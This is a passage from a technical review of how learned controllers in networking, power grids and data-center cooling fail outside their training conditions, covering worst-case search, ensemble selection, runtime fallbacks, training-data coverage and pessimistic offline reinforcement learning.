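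In tests, Yang and colleagues split the range into 50 slices and repeated the check at every step. Canopy was certified to satisfy the noise rule in all 50 slices at 44% to 70% of steps, depending on the traces, and Orca at fewer than 5%. A missing certificate does not prove that the controller will misbehave, because the computed bounds are wider than the true range of outputs. An alarm based on missing certificates would also go off too often to be useful, at 30% to 56% of steps even with Canopy.

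### Searching for the worst network

Testing a controller on typical networks gives little evidence of how it will behave on rare ones, so some researchers train a second program to search for conditions in which it performs badly. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to both learned and hand-written controllers. The program changes either the network or one of the readings the controller receives, and its reward rises as the controller uses less of the link. A controller can also leave capacity unused because it sends cautiously, which shortens the queues. To exclude such cases, *CCLab* penalizes the program whenever queueing delay falls below its ordinary level.

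In the first experiment, the program falsified the minimum round-trip time, which controllers use to estimate the delay on an empty path. With errors of up to 5%, Orca's use of the link fell by only 0.9 percentage points, while that of BBR, a hand-written algorithm that relies heavily on this estimate, fell by 4.5. With errors of up to 50%, link use fell by 8 points for Orca, 3 for Canopy, 15 for BBR and 11 for Vegas, which is also hand-written. The small effect on Orca doesn't necessarily contradict the failure that Yang and colleagues recorded, because they disturbed a different reading and showed a single run that went wrong. Chen and colleagues averaged over 14 traces, which can hide such a run.

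In the second experiment, the program varied the link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 Mbps, with a limit on how sharply it could change. Chen and colleagues built one damaging trace against each of six controllers, then ran all six on every trace. Random traces under the same limits served as the baseline.

| Controller | Link use, random traces | Link use, worst of six traces | Drop in points | Longest average queueing delay on any of the six |
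|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (learned) | 95.6% | 83.5% | 12 | 72 ms |
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7% | 82.7% | 7 | 79 ms |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 75.7% | 19 | 51 ms |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 17 | 26 ms |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 80.3% | 18 | 55 ms |
| LP | 85.6% | 56.0% | 30 | 41 ms |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are generally more robust than hand-written ones. Their figures for link use support this, but the last column is evidence against it, because the two learned controllers built up the longest queues. They targeted link use because most internet transfers are bulk downloads, for which a longer queue matters less than it would for a video call. The search also missed some of the worst cases. For four of the six controllers, including Orca, the most damaging trace was built against a different controller, so the true worst case may be worse than anything in the table.

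Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, searched for a different quantity, regret. For each simulated network, they subtracted the learned controller's score from the best score among several conventional methods on the same network. A dead link gives a regret near zero because every method fails on it. High regret means the controller failed where success was possible. Separating bad decisions from hopeless conditions also helps when engineers generate test scenarios for power grids.

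One search targeted Sage, a controller trained by offline reinforcement learning on records of conventional algorithms. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage achieved 94% less throughput than BBR because it backed off sharply after each loss and recovered slowly. Across all the scenarios the search found, the gap averaged 63.8%, compared with 1.7% on ordinary networks.

This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who tested other controllers and compared each one with its own ordinary performance. Hè and colleagues compared Sage with the best of three conventional algorithms, chosen after the fact for each network, a standard no single conventional algorithm would have met everywhere. Still, the 94% case is a silent failure. Nothing in Sage's output distinguished it from a sensible response to a congested link, and the operator would have needed to run BBR on the same link to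 detect the problem.

### Hand-written rules also fail

One objection is that silent failure is not peculiar to learned controllers. Cubic mishandles random loss, LP's link use fell more than any other controller's in the *CCLab* tests, and neither raises an alarm. Rejecting every controller that fails silently would therefore mean rejecting those the internet already relies on.

Engineers can establish more beforehand about a controller with written rules than about a learned one. Anyone who reads Cubic's rule for responding to loss can predict that it will waste capacity on a lossy radio link. Chen and colleagues could also explain LP's collapse step by step. The damaging trace raises and lowers the bandwidth in waves, and each fall leaves some packets in the queue. After several waves, the delay crosses LP's threshold. LP then cuts its window by half or more and rebuilds it so slowly that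 the next cut comes before it has recovered. LP's designers wanted it to yield to other traffic, so it was working as intended, but in conditions that didn't suit it. The researchers could show that Orca's window follows the bandwidth closely, but no written rule explains why it does or when it would stop.

Hand-written rules also make it possible to prove how an algorithm will behave. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025) reviews proofs that certain hand-written algorithms can starve a connection of bandwidth, as well as a method that generates new algorithms to meet stated performance guarantees. A proof of starvation tells an operator which conditions to avoid. A comparable proof for Sage would need a mathematical model of its neural network, the Linux networking code and the changing link over hundreds of round trips, which Hè and colleagues consider intractable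 in practice. Canopy's more limited certificates cover one decision at a time and only part of the input range.

### Choosing among trained copies by their agreement

Before deployment, an engineer can at least choose the best of several trained networks. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, trained more than 100 copies of Aurora that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and kept 16 that did well under training conditions. In training, the initial sending rate was at most 1.5 times the link's capacity. The new test raised this limit to eight times, on links with little room for queues, so many packets were lost at the start. Only seven of the 16 copies performed well under these conditions.

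The researchers then tried to identify the good copies without using these test results. For each pair of copies, a verification program searched for the largest difference between their outputs on any input in a specified range. It repeatedly checked whether any input made the outputs differ by at least a given amount, such as 5, and adjusted that amount until it reached the maximum. A copy's disagreement score is the average of its maximum differences from all the others.

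In a group of four copies, A, B and C might differ from one another by at most 3, while D differs from them by 9, 10 and 8. D's score is the average of its differences, 9, and the others score below 5, so D is removed first. Amir and colleagues removed the quarter of the copies with the highest scores, recalculated the scores and repeated. This removed all nine bad copies of Aurora and four of the seven good ones, leaving three.

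The method assumes that there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. Training data force all the copies to behave similarly in familiar states. In unfamiliar states, only a rule that they have all learned keeps their behavior similar, and copies that learned some accidental pattern instead will tend to behave differently from one another. Since the score depends on the largest difference, a disagreement on even one input in the range can expose such a copy.

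Selecting copies by their agreement fails when the copies share an error, as the ReLU networks of Rocha and colleagues did beyond their training range. If most of the 16 copies of Aurora had erred in the same direction, the procedure would have kept them and discarded the good ones.

The procedure also works less well when a task has several good solutions. Among the copies it removed, good pairs still differed 79% as much as bad pairs. In a second batch, trained on longer connections, the figure was 37%, a much clearer separation. The engineer must specify the range of unfamiliar inputs in advance, so the procedure offers no assurance about conditions nobody thought of.

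Quicker approximations were less reliable. When Amir and colleagues replaced the verification program with 1,000 random inputs, or with a search that follows the slope of the difference between copies' outputs, bad copies of Aurora survived under some of the removal rules. These methods can miss the one input on which two copies diverge. The full check took 24,000 queries for the Aurora experiments, and all but 12 finished within 12 hours. It is practical to run once before deployment but too slow to run between packets.

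### Falling back in video streaming

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, three of Aurora's creators, applied its proposed safeguard to a related problem in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They used Pensieve, a learned controller that chooses the picture quality for each four-second piece of a video. If the quality is too high for the connection, playback stops while the next piece loads. The fallback controller followed a simple rule based on how much video the player had already stored.

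Pensieve was trained separately on six collections of network speeds, two from real mobile networks and four artificial. When tested on data from the collection it was trained on, it beat a simple rule every time. In the 30 mismatched combinations it usually lost to the rule, and in some it did worse than picking the video quality at random.

Rotman and colleagues compared three signals for switching to the simple rule:

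- State novelty: a novelty detector checks whether recent network speeds, summarized by their averages and variability, resemble those in training.
- Policy disagreement: five separately trained copies of Pensieve each propose an action, and the detector measures how much the proposals differ.
- Value disagreement: five networks each estimate the future reward that a single copy of Pensieve will collect, and the detector measures how much the estimates differ.

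To make the comparison fair, they set the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well in familiar conditions. In the mismatched tests, state novelty had the best average and worst-case results. Value disagreement had the best single result, probably because it kept using Pensieve in some unfamiliar conditions that Pensieve could handle. Policy disagreement had the poorest average and worst-case results, and its average was below that of random choice.

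That last result is surprising, given that agreement among the copies of Aurora worked well. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five copies of Pensieve had learned different but equally good policies, and so disagreed even in familiar conditions. The threshold then had to be high to avoid constant false alarms, so real problems went undetected. Amir and colleagues needed no threshold because they only ranked the copies against one another, so agreement can apparently be reliable enough for choosing a controller even when it is too noisy for monitoring one.

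In familiar conditions, all three versions of the safeguard did worse than Pensieve alone because they sometimes switched unnecessarily, though they still did better than the simple rule. The state novelty version also waited for three warnings in a row before switching, which takes about 12 seconds of video. A player with half a minute of video stored can keep playing during that wait.

### Fallback within ten milliseconds

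Any intervention on Sage's timescale has to be automatic, because Sage makes a decision every 10 ms. An operator who needed ten seconds to read an alarm and respond would be 1,000 decisions late. Ensembles also filter decisions in data-center cooling, but those decisions come minutes apart. Even another AI model may be too slow to supervise Sage. In *CCA Reimagined*, Qin, Wang and Shangguan (2026) let a large language model adjust the congestion window, but made it wait at least two seconds between interventions so that the effect of each change could show up in the readings.

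The checks that Rotman and colleagues used took between 0.5 and 4 ms on an ordinary processor, with state novelty the fastest. Hè and colleagues use a simpler method, deriving short rules from the failures that their search uncovers. These rules compare current readings with their usual range and then make the controller send a little faster or slower. If no rule applies, Sage's decision stands. With the rules added, Sage uses about half of its 10 ms, up from 41%.

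The first set of rules removed 80% of Sage's performance gap in the damaging scenarios. After three rounds of searching and adding rules, the average gap that a new search could find fell from 63.8% to 3.8%. Retraining Sage on difficult networks, instead of adding rules, made it worse on ordinary ones. The rules also helped in scenarios found by other search methods, so they apply beyond the particular cases used to create them. But they cover only the kinds of failure the search has already found, and a state that matches no rule gets no correction or warning.

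Qin and colleagues describe Mutant, a 2025 system that monitors how well several existing algorithms perform under current conditions and switches among them. It doesn't need to define which conditions are unfamiliar, but its choice can be no better than the best algorithm in the set.

*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) points out that a program that monitors costs and can switch to a standard method as a fallback does not necessarily have a proven limit on how badly it can perform. An evaluation should report which signal triggers the switch, what evidence justifies it, whether the fallback is feasible at that moment, and how often it takes over.

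*Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (2026) goes further on a related problem, dividing a link's capacity among different kinds of traffic. One program proposes a division, and a second enforces fixed limits on it, such as a minimum share for traffic that cannot wait, so a bad proposal can no longer starve that traffic. The proof behind the limits assumes that conditions stay within a stated range. When they leave that range, the system counts the breaches and withdraws its "certified" status for those moments, and in an overload it switches to an emergency mode. The operator still can't intervene in time but can see from the record when the guarantee did not apply.

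Chen and colleagues, like Hè and colleagues, still treated robustness in 2026 as an open question that operators must settle before they deploy learned congestion control widely. A company can measure average throughput in an afternoon, but to find the lossy link on which Sage loses 94%, it has to search deliberately and run a conventional algorithm on the same link for comparison.

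## Measuring which operating states the training data cover

Whether an electricity grid keeps working when a line or generator suddenly fails depends on its operating state. Operators traditionally check this by simulating one failure after another. To save time, researchers have trained classifiers to label each state secure or insecure. Dispatch software could use such a classifier to rule out dangerous actions, so wrongly labeling a state secure could cause a silent failure. While congestion-control researchers look for the networks on which a finished controller does worst, grid researchers have concentrated on an earlier step, choosing which operating states go into the training data.

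### Why records contain few dangerous states

*Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems* (Thams, Venzke and colleagues, 2018) calls a state secure if voltages and power flows stay within their limits even after any one line fails, and if small disturbances die away quickly. The damping ratio, which measures how quickly they die away, must be at least 3%. At 0% an oscillation continues forever, and below 0% it grows. The security boundary is the set of states where the label switches from secure to insecure.

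Grids are so reliable that their records contain few states near or beyond this boundary. If one recorded hour in 1,000 is insecure, a classifier that labels everything secure is right 99.9% of the time and never gives a warning. Records also lack most possible equipment failures. Konstantelos, Sun and colleagues (2019) note in *Using Vine Copulas to Generate Representative System States for Machine Learning* that conventional checks usually focus on failures that are likely or have happened before, which leaves operators unaware of others that may be critical.

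### Four measures of coverage

In the earlier cooling plant example, computing load always rose with outdoor temperature. If both variables are scaled to run from 0 to 1, every record lies near the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A cold day with heavy computing, at temperature 0.1 and load 0.9, is far from that line.

| Measure | Method | Result for the cold, busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Per-variable range | Compare each value with the lowest and highest on record | Both values familiar |
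| Occupied cells | Cut each variable into bins and look for a record in the same cell | Cell empty |
| Distance to the nearest training point | Measure the gap to the most similar record | About 0.57, over half of either range |
| Density | Estimate how many records lie nearby | Close to zero |

Only the range check misses the new combination, but the other measures have weaknesses too. Whether a cell is empty depends on where the engineer draws the bin edges. Distance depends on how the engineer scales the variables, and a single faulty record near the new state would make that state look covered. That record would have little effect on a density estimate, but a density estimate needs many records in every neighborhood, and with ten variables there are never enough. Even if a year of records taken every five minutes were spread evenly over all combinations, a new state would typically be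 more than a quarter of a variable's full range away from the nearest record.

Ranges are the easiest measure of coverage to report. *A Benchmark Graph Dataset for Transient Stability Assessment* (2026) shows how evenly its 20,000 simulated scenarios are spread over the ranges of two scaling factors, 0.60 to 1.25 for loads and 0.90 to 1.10 for generation. This spread doesn't show whether any scenario combines high demand in one town with low demand in the next.

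### Why most empty cells do not matter

Dividing each of ten variables into ten bins gives 10 billion (10^10) cells. A year of five-minute records has 105,120 points, so it can fill at most about 0.001% of the cells. In *Efficient Creation of Datasets for Data-Driven Power System Applications*, Venzke, Molzahn and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) count 72 control variables, and therefore 10^72 combinations, for a standard test grid with 118 buses (points where lines, generators and loads connect).

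Most of these combinations are infeasible, meaning they would break at least one operating limit. Venzke and colleagues found a way to discard many of them at once. Suppose two generators can each produce up to 100 MW but share a line that carries at most 80 MW. If both produce 70 MW, the state is infeasible, and the nearest feasible state has both at 40 MW. On a chart with one generator's output on each axis, the method draws a straight line through this feasible state, at right angles to the path between the two states, and discards everything beyond it, which is 68% of the chart.

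Cutting this way is safe only if the feasible region has no dents, and a real grid's region may have them. Venzke and colleagues therefore use a convex relaxation, a larger region without dents that contains the real one, so any state outside it is infeasible. In 15 test cases with up to 500 buses, the fraction of the original space that remained after cutting ranged from 3 × 10^−40 to about 0.03, with a median of 7 × 10^−8.

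If the ten-variable plant matched that median, about 700 of its 10 billion cells would remain. A year of records could then cover all 700, or only seven of them, leaving 99% empty. In either case, coverage measured against the full count would be about 0.001% or less. Nobody knows the right count for a large system, because the method removes only cells proven infeasible.

The remaining cells also differ in importance. Thams and colleagues counted about 2.5 million combinations of generator outputs, in steps of 1 MW, for a 14-bus grid with one fixed pattern of demand. Only 1,457 of them (0.06%) had a damping ratio between 2.75% and 3.25%. A classifier that has learned where this narrow band lies can easily label most other states.

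Discarding infeasible states makes sense for a classifier, which can label them all insecure, but less sense for a controller. A grid under stress can violate its operating limits for a while, and a controller that has to bring it back within them needs training in those states.

### Searching for the boundary

Thams and colleagues use "directed walks" to find boundary states. Each walk starts from one of the states left after the discarding and changes the generators' output in the direction that moves the damping ratio toward 3% fastest. The steps get shorter as the walk approaches the boundary. When a walk reaches the band, the program also tests the neighboring states. During the walk, the program simulates only the line failure it ranks as most critical, and it checks the others afterwards.

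The usual alternative, importance sampling, draws a batch of random states, notes which fall near the boundary and draws more like them. On a 162-bus grid, it found 901 boundary states in 36 hours, while directed walks found 183,295 in 37 hours. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) points out that if the first batch in such two-stage methods misses part of the boundary, later batches are even less likely to find it.

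The better database produced a better classifier. Thams and colleagues trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, on each database and tested both trees on 90,000 unseen states, half from each method. The tree trained on directed walks classified 85.9% of the states correctly, compared with 73.0% for the other tree. Even 73.0% overstates how well the second tree performed. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, the first tree scored 0.62 and the second scored −0.09.

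In *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025) combined directed walks with Venzke and colleagues' discarding method and published the program. About 80% of the states it produced were near the boundary. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed secure states and false "secure" labels into one number, where 1 is perfect.

| Training states | 39-bus grid, uniform test | 39-bus grid, boundary test | 162-bus grid, uniform test | 162-bus grid, boundary test |
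|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Importance sampling | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Boundary search | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

An engineer who tested the uniformly trained tree on more uniform samples would measure 0.98 and have no reason to expect 0.42 at the boundary. The boundary test favors the third tree, because the same generator produced the test states and that tree's training states. But the third tree also did well on the uniform test, so it lost little by training mostly on difficult cases.

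Training on boundary states alone is not enough. Venzke and colleagues compared neural networks trained on a full dataset with ones trained only on its boundary states. For the 162-bus grid with line failures, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 31.9%, although the boundary set was also less than a fifth the size of the full one. For a 39-bus grid with line failures, accuracy barely changed, from 81.0% to 80.4%. The mix of labels also matters. When Giraud and colleagues rebalanced a dataset to contain equal numbers of secure and insecure states, the F1 score at the boundary rose from 0.59 to 0.85.

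### Sampling realistic combinations

A boundary search ignores how often a state occurs in practice. *Constrained Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Representative Power Flow Datasets* (2025) similarly objects that uniform sampling produces datasets that don't match the real distribution of operating conditions. Correlation between demands can greatly change how often a state occurs. For example, two towns' demands are both in their top tenth 1% of the time if they vary independently, but 10% of the time if they always rise and fall together.

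A copula describes how variables move together, separately from how each one varies on its own. Konstantelos and colleagues replaced each reading with its rank among all readings of that variable, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and fitted a vine copula to the ranks. A vine copula builds the joint pattern of many variables from pairs of variables. They then drew new sets of ranks from the fitted copula and converted them back into megawatts.

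The researchers fitted the copula to 14,250 five-minute readings from the French grid in early 2012, drew 40,000 new states from it, and simulated four line failures on the 118-bus test grid. In the vast majority of comparisons on held-out readings, decision trees trained on the new states outperformed trees trained on the original readings. Accuracy rose modestly, but an "unsafe" label was correct much more often. In one comparison, the errors of the trees trained on the original readings clustered at combinations of total demand and wind power where those trees had few training states. This supports using the density of training states to measure coverage.

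The held-out readings were a random tenth of the total, so many were probably taken within minutes of a training reading. The test therefore gives little evidence about unfamiliar conditions. The program converts ranks back to values using the recorded data, so no variable can go beyond its recorded range. If the records stop at 30 °C, a copula can generate a cold day with heavy computing but not a 42 °C day.

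### Equipment outages and newer generators

The number of states grows quickly when several lines can fail at once. Thams and colleagues considered 159 single line failures on the 162-bus grid, which can be combined into 12,561 pairs and 657,359 triples. *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (2026) estimates that simulating one failure in 120,000 states of a 68-bus grid takes about 6.7 processor hours. At that rate, simulating all the pairs would take one processor nearly ten years.

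As a shortcut, Thams and colleagues combined the two worst single failures for each state, which often but not always gives the worst pair. They found 52,107 new boundary states in 8.5 hours. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) instead trains a generator to propose the outages likely to do the most damage in the current state. The combinations of outages in its training data were chosen with a quick risk estimate, so the generator may never learn about combinations whose risk the estimate understates.

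That generator is a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data. Several recent projects use diffusion models to create operating states. *An LLM-Enabled Frequency-Aware Flow Diffusion Model for Natural-Language-Guided Power System Scenario Generation* (2026) warns that standard diffusion models smooth out fast changes, so their output may be missing sudden swings in wind or demand. *Operationally Feasible Synthetic Power-Grid Scenarios via Learning the AC-Operable Joint Distribution* (2026) reports that the power-flow equations had a solution for 98.6% of its generated scenarios on a 14-bus grid. This tests realism rather than coverage, since a generator that only repeated one ordinary state would score 100%.

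Other projects target abnormal states more directly. *GENCO* (2026) introduces a public data generator that includes off-nominal conditions, and compares existing tools partly by whether they can remove more than two components at once. *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) tests its data generator by requesting the same total load and number of running power generators for an intact grid and for versions with one or two lines missing. Any difference in how many of the results are workable must then come from the missing lines.

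More varied training data do not always help. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) trained networks on small grids and tested them on an unseen 500-bus grid. Varying the electrical properties of the lines during training improved the results by up to 54.6%, but randomly removing lines and generators did not consistently help. Training on several small grids worked only as well as training on the best single one, and neither came close to training on the large grid itself. As with the traffic signals, training on a few conditions close to the new one may help more than training on a wide range of conditions.

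### The percentile check at Frontier

Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, used a coverage check on the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They trained a model on 49,869 ten-minute records from 2023 to predict how much power the cooling equipment uses. Then they replayed the year and searched each interval for slightly warmer water or a slower flow that the model predicted would have saved power. They kept a change only if the resulting water temperature, total flow, average temperature rise and total heat each lay between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. After this and other filters, 1,791 changes remained, with a predicted total saving of 13.4 MWh a year.

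Like any range check, this one can miss new combinations. If four features always rise together and each has ten bins, the records fill about ten of the 10,000 cells, but a range check accepts nearly all 10,000. Checking Frontier's four features would catch some of these cases. The temperature rise depends on both heat and flow, so normal heat with a third of the normal flow would triple the temperature rise and probably fail the check. But if the plant had used 23 °C water only when the heat was below 10 MW, and 19 °C water otherwise, a state with 23 °C water and 15 MW of heat could pass all four checks, even though the model had no data on the equipment's power needs in that state.

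The check also rejects some ordinary states. For each feature, 2% of records fall outside the limits, so up to 8% of normal intervals, or about 11 a day, could fail. Widening the limits would reduce these false alarms but admit even more new combinations.

In this study, another safeguard probably did more to keep the proposals within familiar operating states. Each proposal started from a recorded state and stayed close to it, because the changes that passed all the filters raised the water temperature by at most 0.6 °C and cut no flow by more than 5%. In live operation, however, the plant itself could drift into an unfamiliar state, and a small change from there would still leave it in one.

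### Events nobody simulated, and shadow mode

A coverage measure can flag an event that nobody predicted, provided the event changes the readings. If a flood and a strike together produce an unusual mix of loads, the readings will be far from the nearest record. But the measure can miss an event that, like the clogged valve, changes only how the plant responds.

A secure label also covers only the listed failures. Thams and colleagues left two lines of the 14-bus grid off their list because the grid could not survive losing either one, so no state would have counted as secure. They reasonably regard this as a flaw in the public test data, but even a database that covered every operating state would contain no warning about those two lines.

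Running a learned controller in shadow mode can reveal events that nobody listed. The learned controller receives live readings and computes actions while the existing controller keeps running the plant. Engineers can record how often the live states fall outside the training data and where the two controllers disagree, at no risk to the equipment. However, a short trial will probably miss rare events. An event that happens once every two years on average has only about a 12% chance of appearing in a three-month trial, and a once-a-decade event has about a 2.5% chance.

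Shadow mode also can't show what the learned controller's actions would have done, or which unfamiliar states they would have led to. The Frontier replay has the same limitation, because Jadhav and Liu kept the temperature of the returning water at its recorded value, although warmer or slower water would actually come back hotter. They acknowledge that they have not tested their method on newly collected data or in control of the plant.

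A detailed simulation can show those consequences. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) adapts a digital twin (a physics-based simulation) of Frontier's cooling system so that learned controllers can train and run in it. Engineers could use it to simulate hot days and heavy loads that the 2023 records lack, but it would include faults such as a clogged valve only if someone had thought to model them.

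## Controllers trained from plant records: overestimated actions and pessimism

Records of ordinary operation are also risky to train a controller on. RL normally learns by trial and error, which few operators would allow on a live plant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) warns that such trials could overheat servers and shut them down. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) cites similar risks as the reason for training offline, in a simulator that adds conditions the data centers have not yet experienced. A plant without an accurate simulator usually has years of logs, and offline RL can learn from those alone.

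The logs are long, but they show the results of very few actions in each state because a rule-based controller responds to the same readings in the same way every day. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* that operating requirements confine the data to limited ranges, and that rare or abnormal cases are costly to collect.

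### How an untried action comes to look best

Many offline RL methods estimate a value Q for each action in each state. Q is the total future reward from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% and a reward two steps away for 81%. Training moves each estimate toward a target:

target = reward + 0.9 × (highest Q of any action in the next state)

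Suppose a plant can run its pumps at low, medium or high speed, and the old controller used only medium and high. Medium earns a reward of 6 per step, and high earns 5 because it uses more electricity. Low would earn 1 because the rooms would overheat, but nobody has tried it. For simplicity, assume that the state never changes. Running at medium forever is worth 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 60. One step at high followed by medium is worth 5 + 54 = 59, and one step at low followed by medium is worth 1 + 54 = 55.

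The network has learned the correct values for medium and high. Its value for low depends on how it happens to extrapolate, and could be 70. The next target for medium is then 6 + 0.9 × 70 = 69, although the records contain no new information about medium. Because the network computes all three values with shared coefficients, the estimate for low tends to rise along with the others. If it stays 10 above medium, the estimates climb as follows:

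| Round of updates | Medium | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 59 | 70 |
| 1 | 69 | 68 | 79 |
| 2 | 77.1 | 76.1 | 87.1 |
| 3 | 84.4 | 83.4 | 94.4 |
| Limit | 150 | 149 | 160 |

The finished controller runs the pumps at low speed and estimates a total reward of 160, but it collects 1 per step, for a total of 10. A controller learning on the live plant would have tried low speed, received the poor reward and corrected its estimate, but the logs contain nothing that could correct it. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this problem extrapolation error. In a plant whose state does change, the inflated value also passes back to every state that leads to this one, shrinking by only a tenth at each step.

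Errors in the two directions don't cancel out. If the network had put low at 40, the mistake would have done no harm, because medium would still have had the highest estimate. If a plant has five untried actions like this one, and each estimate is independently as likely to be 15 too high as 15 too low, there is a 97% chance that at least one looks better than medium.

An engineer can catch the largest overestimates before deployment. No recorded reward exceeds 6, so an estimated total above 60 should raise suspicion. But this check could miss an inflated estimate in a state where the true total is 20, because the estimate could still be well below 60.

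*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) shows the effect in Atari video games. When the records came from a single policy, standard algorithms trained on them played worse than that policy. The best algorithms also had stable value estimates.

### Making untried actions look worse

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means lowering an action's estimated value, or excluding the action, when the records contain little evidence about it. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this by changing what the network minimizes in training, with the aim of learning values that are no higher than the true ones. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) gives a simple form of the rule:

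loss = ordinary error + α × (average Q over all actions − average Q over recorded actions)

The ordinary error measures how far the estimates are from their targets, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the records use medium and high equally often, the bracket in the pump example starts at 63 − 59.5 = 3.5. The easiest way to shrink it is to lower the value of low, which appears only in the first average. If training lowers that value to 40, the bracket becomes 53 − 59.5 = −6.5, and medium has the highest value. Medium's next target is then 6 + 0.9 × 60 = 60, so its estimate never starts to climb. The estimate of 40 for low is also wrong, since the true value is 55, but the controller still chooses correctly.

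A common variant, given in *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2023), replaces the first average with the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the values. This logarithm is close to the largest value, here 70, so the penalty applies almost entirely to the action with the highest estimated value.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* restricts the choice of actions instead. A second network learns to generate actions similar to the recorded ones, and the controller picks the best of these. This excludes low, so the target for medium is again 60.

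Model-based methods train a simulator on the records, then train the controller in it, with a penalty wherever the simulator is unreliable. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier examples, MOPO and MOReL. MOPO subtracts a multiple of the simulator's uncertainty from the reward. If the simulator wrongly predicts a reward of 8 for low, with an uncertainty of 3 and a multiplier of 1, the controller receives 5 and chooses medium instead. MOReL ends the simulated run when the simulators in an ensemble disagree too much. The cooling controller built by Google and Trane also penalizes ensemble disagreement.

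### DeepThermal in four coal plants

DeepThermal recommends settings for burning coal efficiently, and four large power plants in China have installed it. The plants are only partly automated and depend heavily on their operators' experience. Zhan and colleagues trained the system on one to two years of records from more than 800 sensors. They left out older data because worn or replaced equipment might have changed how a plant responds. Each plant had one to two million records after processing, and the system had 30 to 50 settings to choose at each step. The reward was weighted 0.8 for combustion efficiency and 0.2 for lower nitrogen oxide emissions, with separate limits on quantities such as load, pressure and temperature.

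The controller practiced in a neural-network simulator of the boiler, and two filters checked each simulated step. One filter added small random changes to the simulator's input. If the output then varied too much, the program discarded the step. The other estimated the density p, a measure of how common similar states and actions are in the records. Below a threshold l, the program reduced the reward r:

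adjusted reward = r ÷ (1 + κ × (l − p))

With κ = 5 and a density 0.2 below the threshold, the controller receives 5 instead of a reward of 10. Zhan and colleagues reduce the reward for such steps rather than discard them because a simulator can be accurate beyond its data if the underlying pattern is simple.

The researchers tested the system at all four plants and published detailed results for two of them, Nanning and Langfang, at three load levels each. In these tests, operators entered the recommended settings by hand for one to two hours. Combustion efficiency peaked at 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above its starting value, with the largest rise from 93.34% to 93.99%. Gains of this size would be worthwhile, since half a point saves a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But these are peak values, and there was no parallel run to show how much efficiency would have drifted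 under the operators' own settings.

The operators could reject a strange recommendation, but the display gave them little help in recognizing one. It showed a recommended value in yellow if it differed moderately from the current setting and in red if it differed greatly, to signal that the operator should change the setting. The color didn't depend on how much evidence supported the recommendation, so in an unfamiliar state a badly wrong value could appear in red and look like the most urgent one to follow.

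### Closed-loop cooling in a commercial data center

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that works without an operator. Every five minutes, it reads the sensors in a server room and sends fan speeds and valve openings directly to the air-cooling units, a total of 22 settings in a room with 11 units. The researchers trained it on 15 to 20 months of records from two rooms in a Chinese data center, where PID controllers, a standard kind of feedback control, had run the units. In a published sample of PID operation, several fans stayed at almost the same speed for long periods. Such records contain little evidence about other speeds.

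In training, the policy π chooses an action for each recorded state s, where the old controller chose action a. Training maximizes the average of

λ × Q − (π(s) − a)² − T

The first term rewards high estimated value, and the second penalizes distance from the recorded action. If fan speed is scaled from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.1 from the recorded speed adds a penalty of 0.01, and a difference of 0.4 adds 0.16, so small departures are barely penalized. The term T, which comes from physics, uses two models. One predicts how the room will change over the next step, the other predicts the same change in reverse, and T measures how far the two predictions are from being equal and opposite. T therefore penalizes implausible actions even where the records contain nothing to compare them with.

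The data center's operator let the researchers control first four units, then six, then all of them. The table shows the units' energy use as a share of the servers'.

| Controller | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| PID, May | 4.32–4.42% | 6.03–6.04% |
| Learned, 4 units, May | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| Learned, 6 units, September | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| Learned, all units, October or November | 3.40% | 4.85% |

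Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14% to 21%. The fairest comparison is between neighboring days in May with similar server loads, where savings were 14% to 18%. The largest savings come from comparing autumn with May. The researchers also compared the days just before and after the learned controller took over all the units. Energy use fell while server load and water temperature stayed about the same, so the season probably doesn't explain most of the saving.

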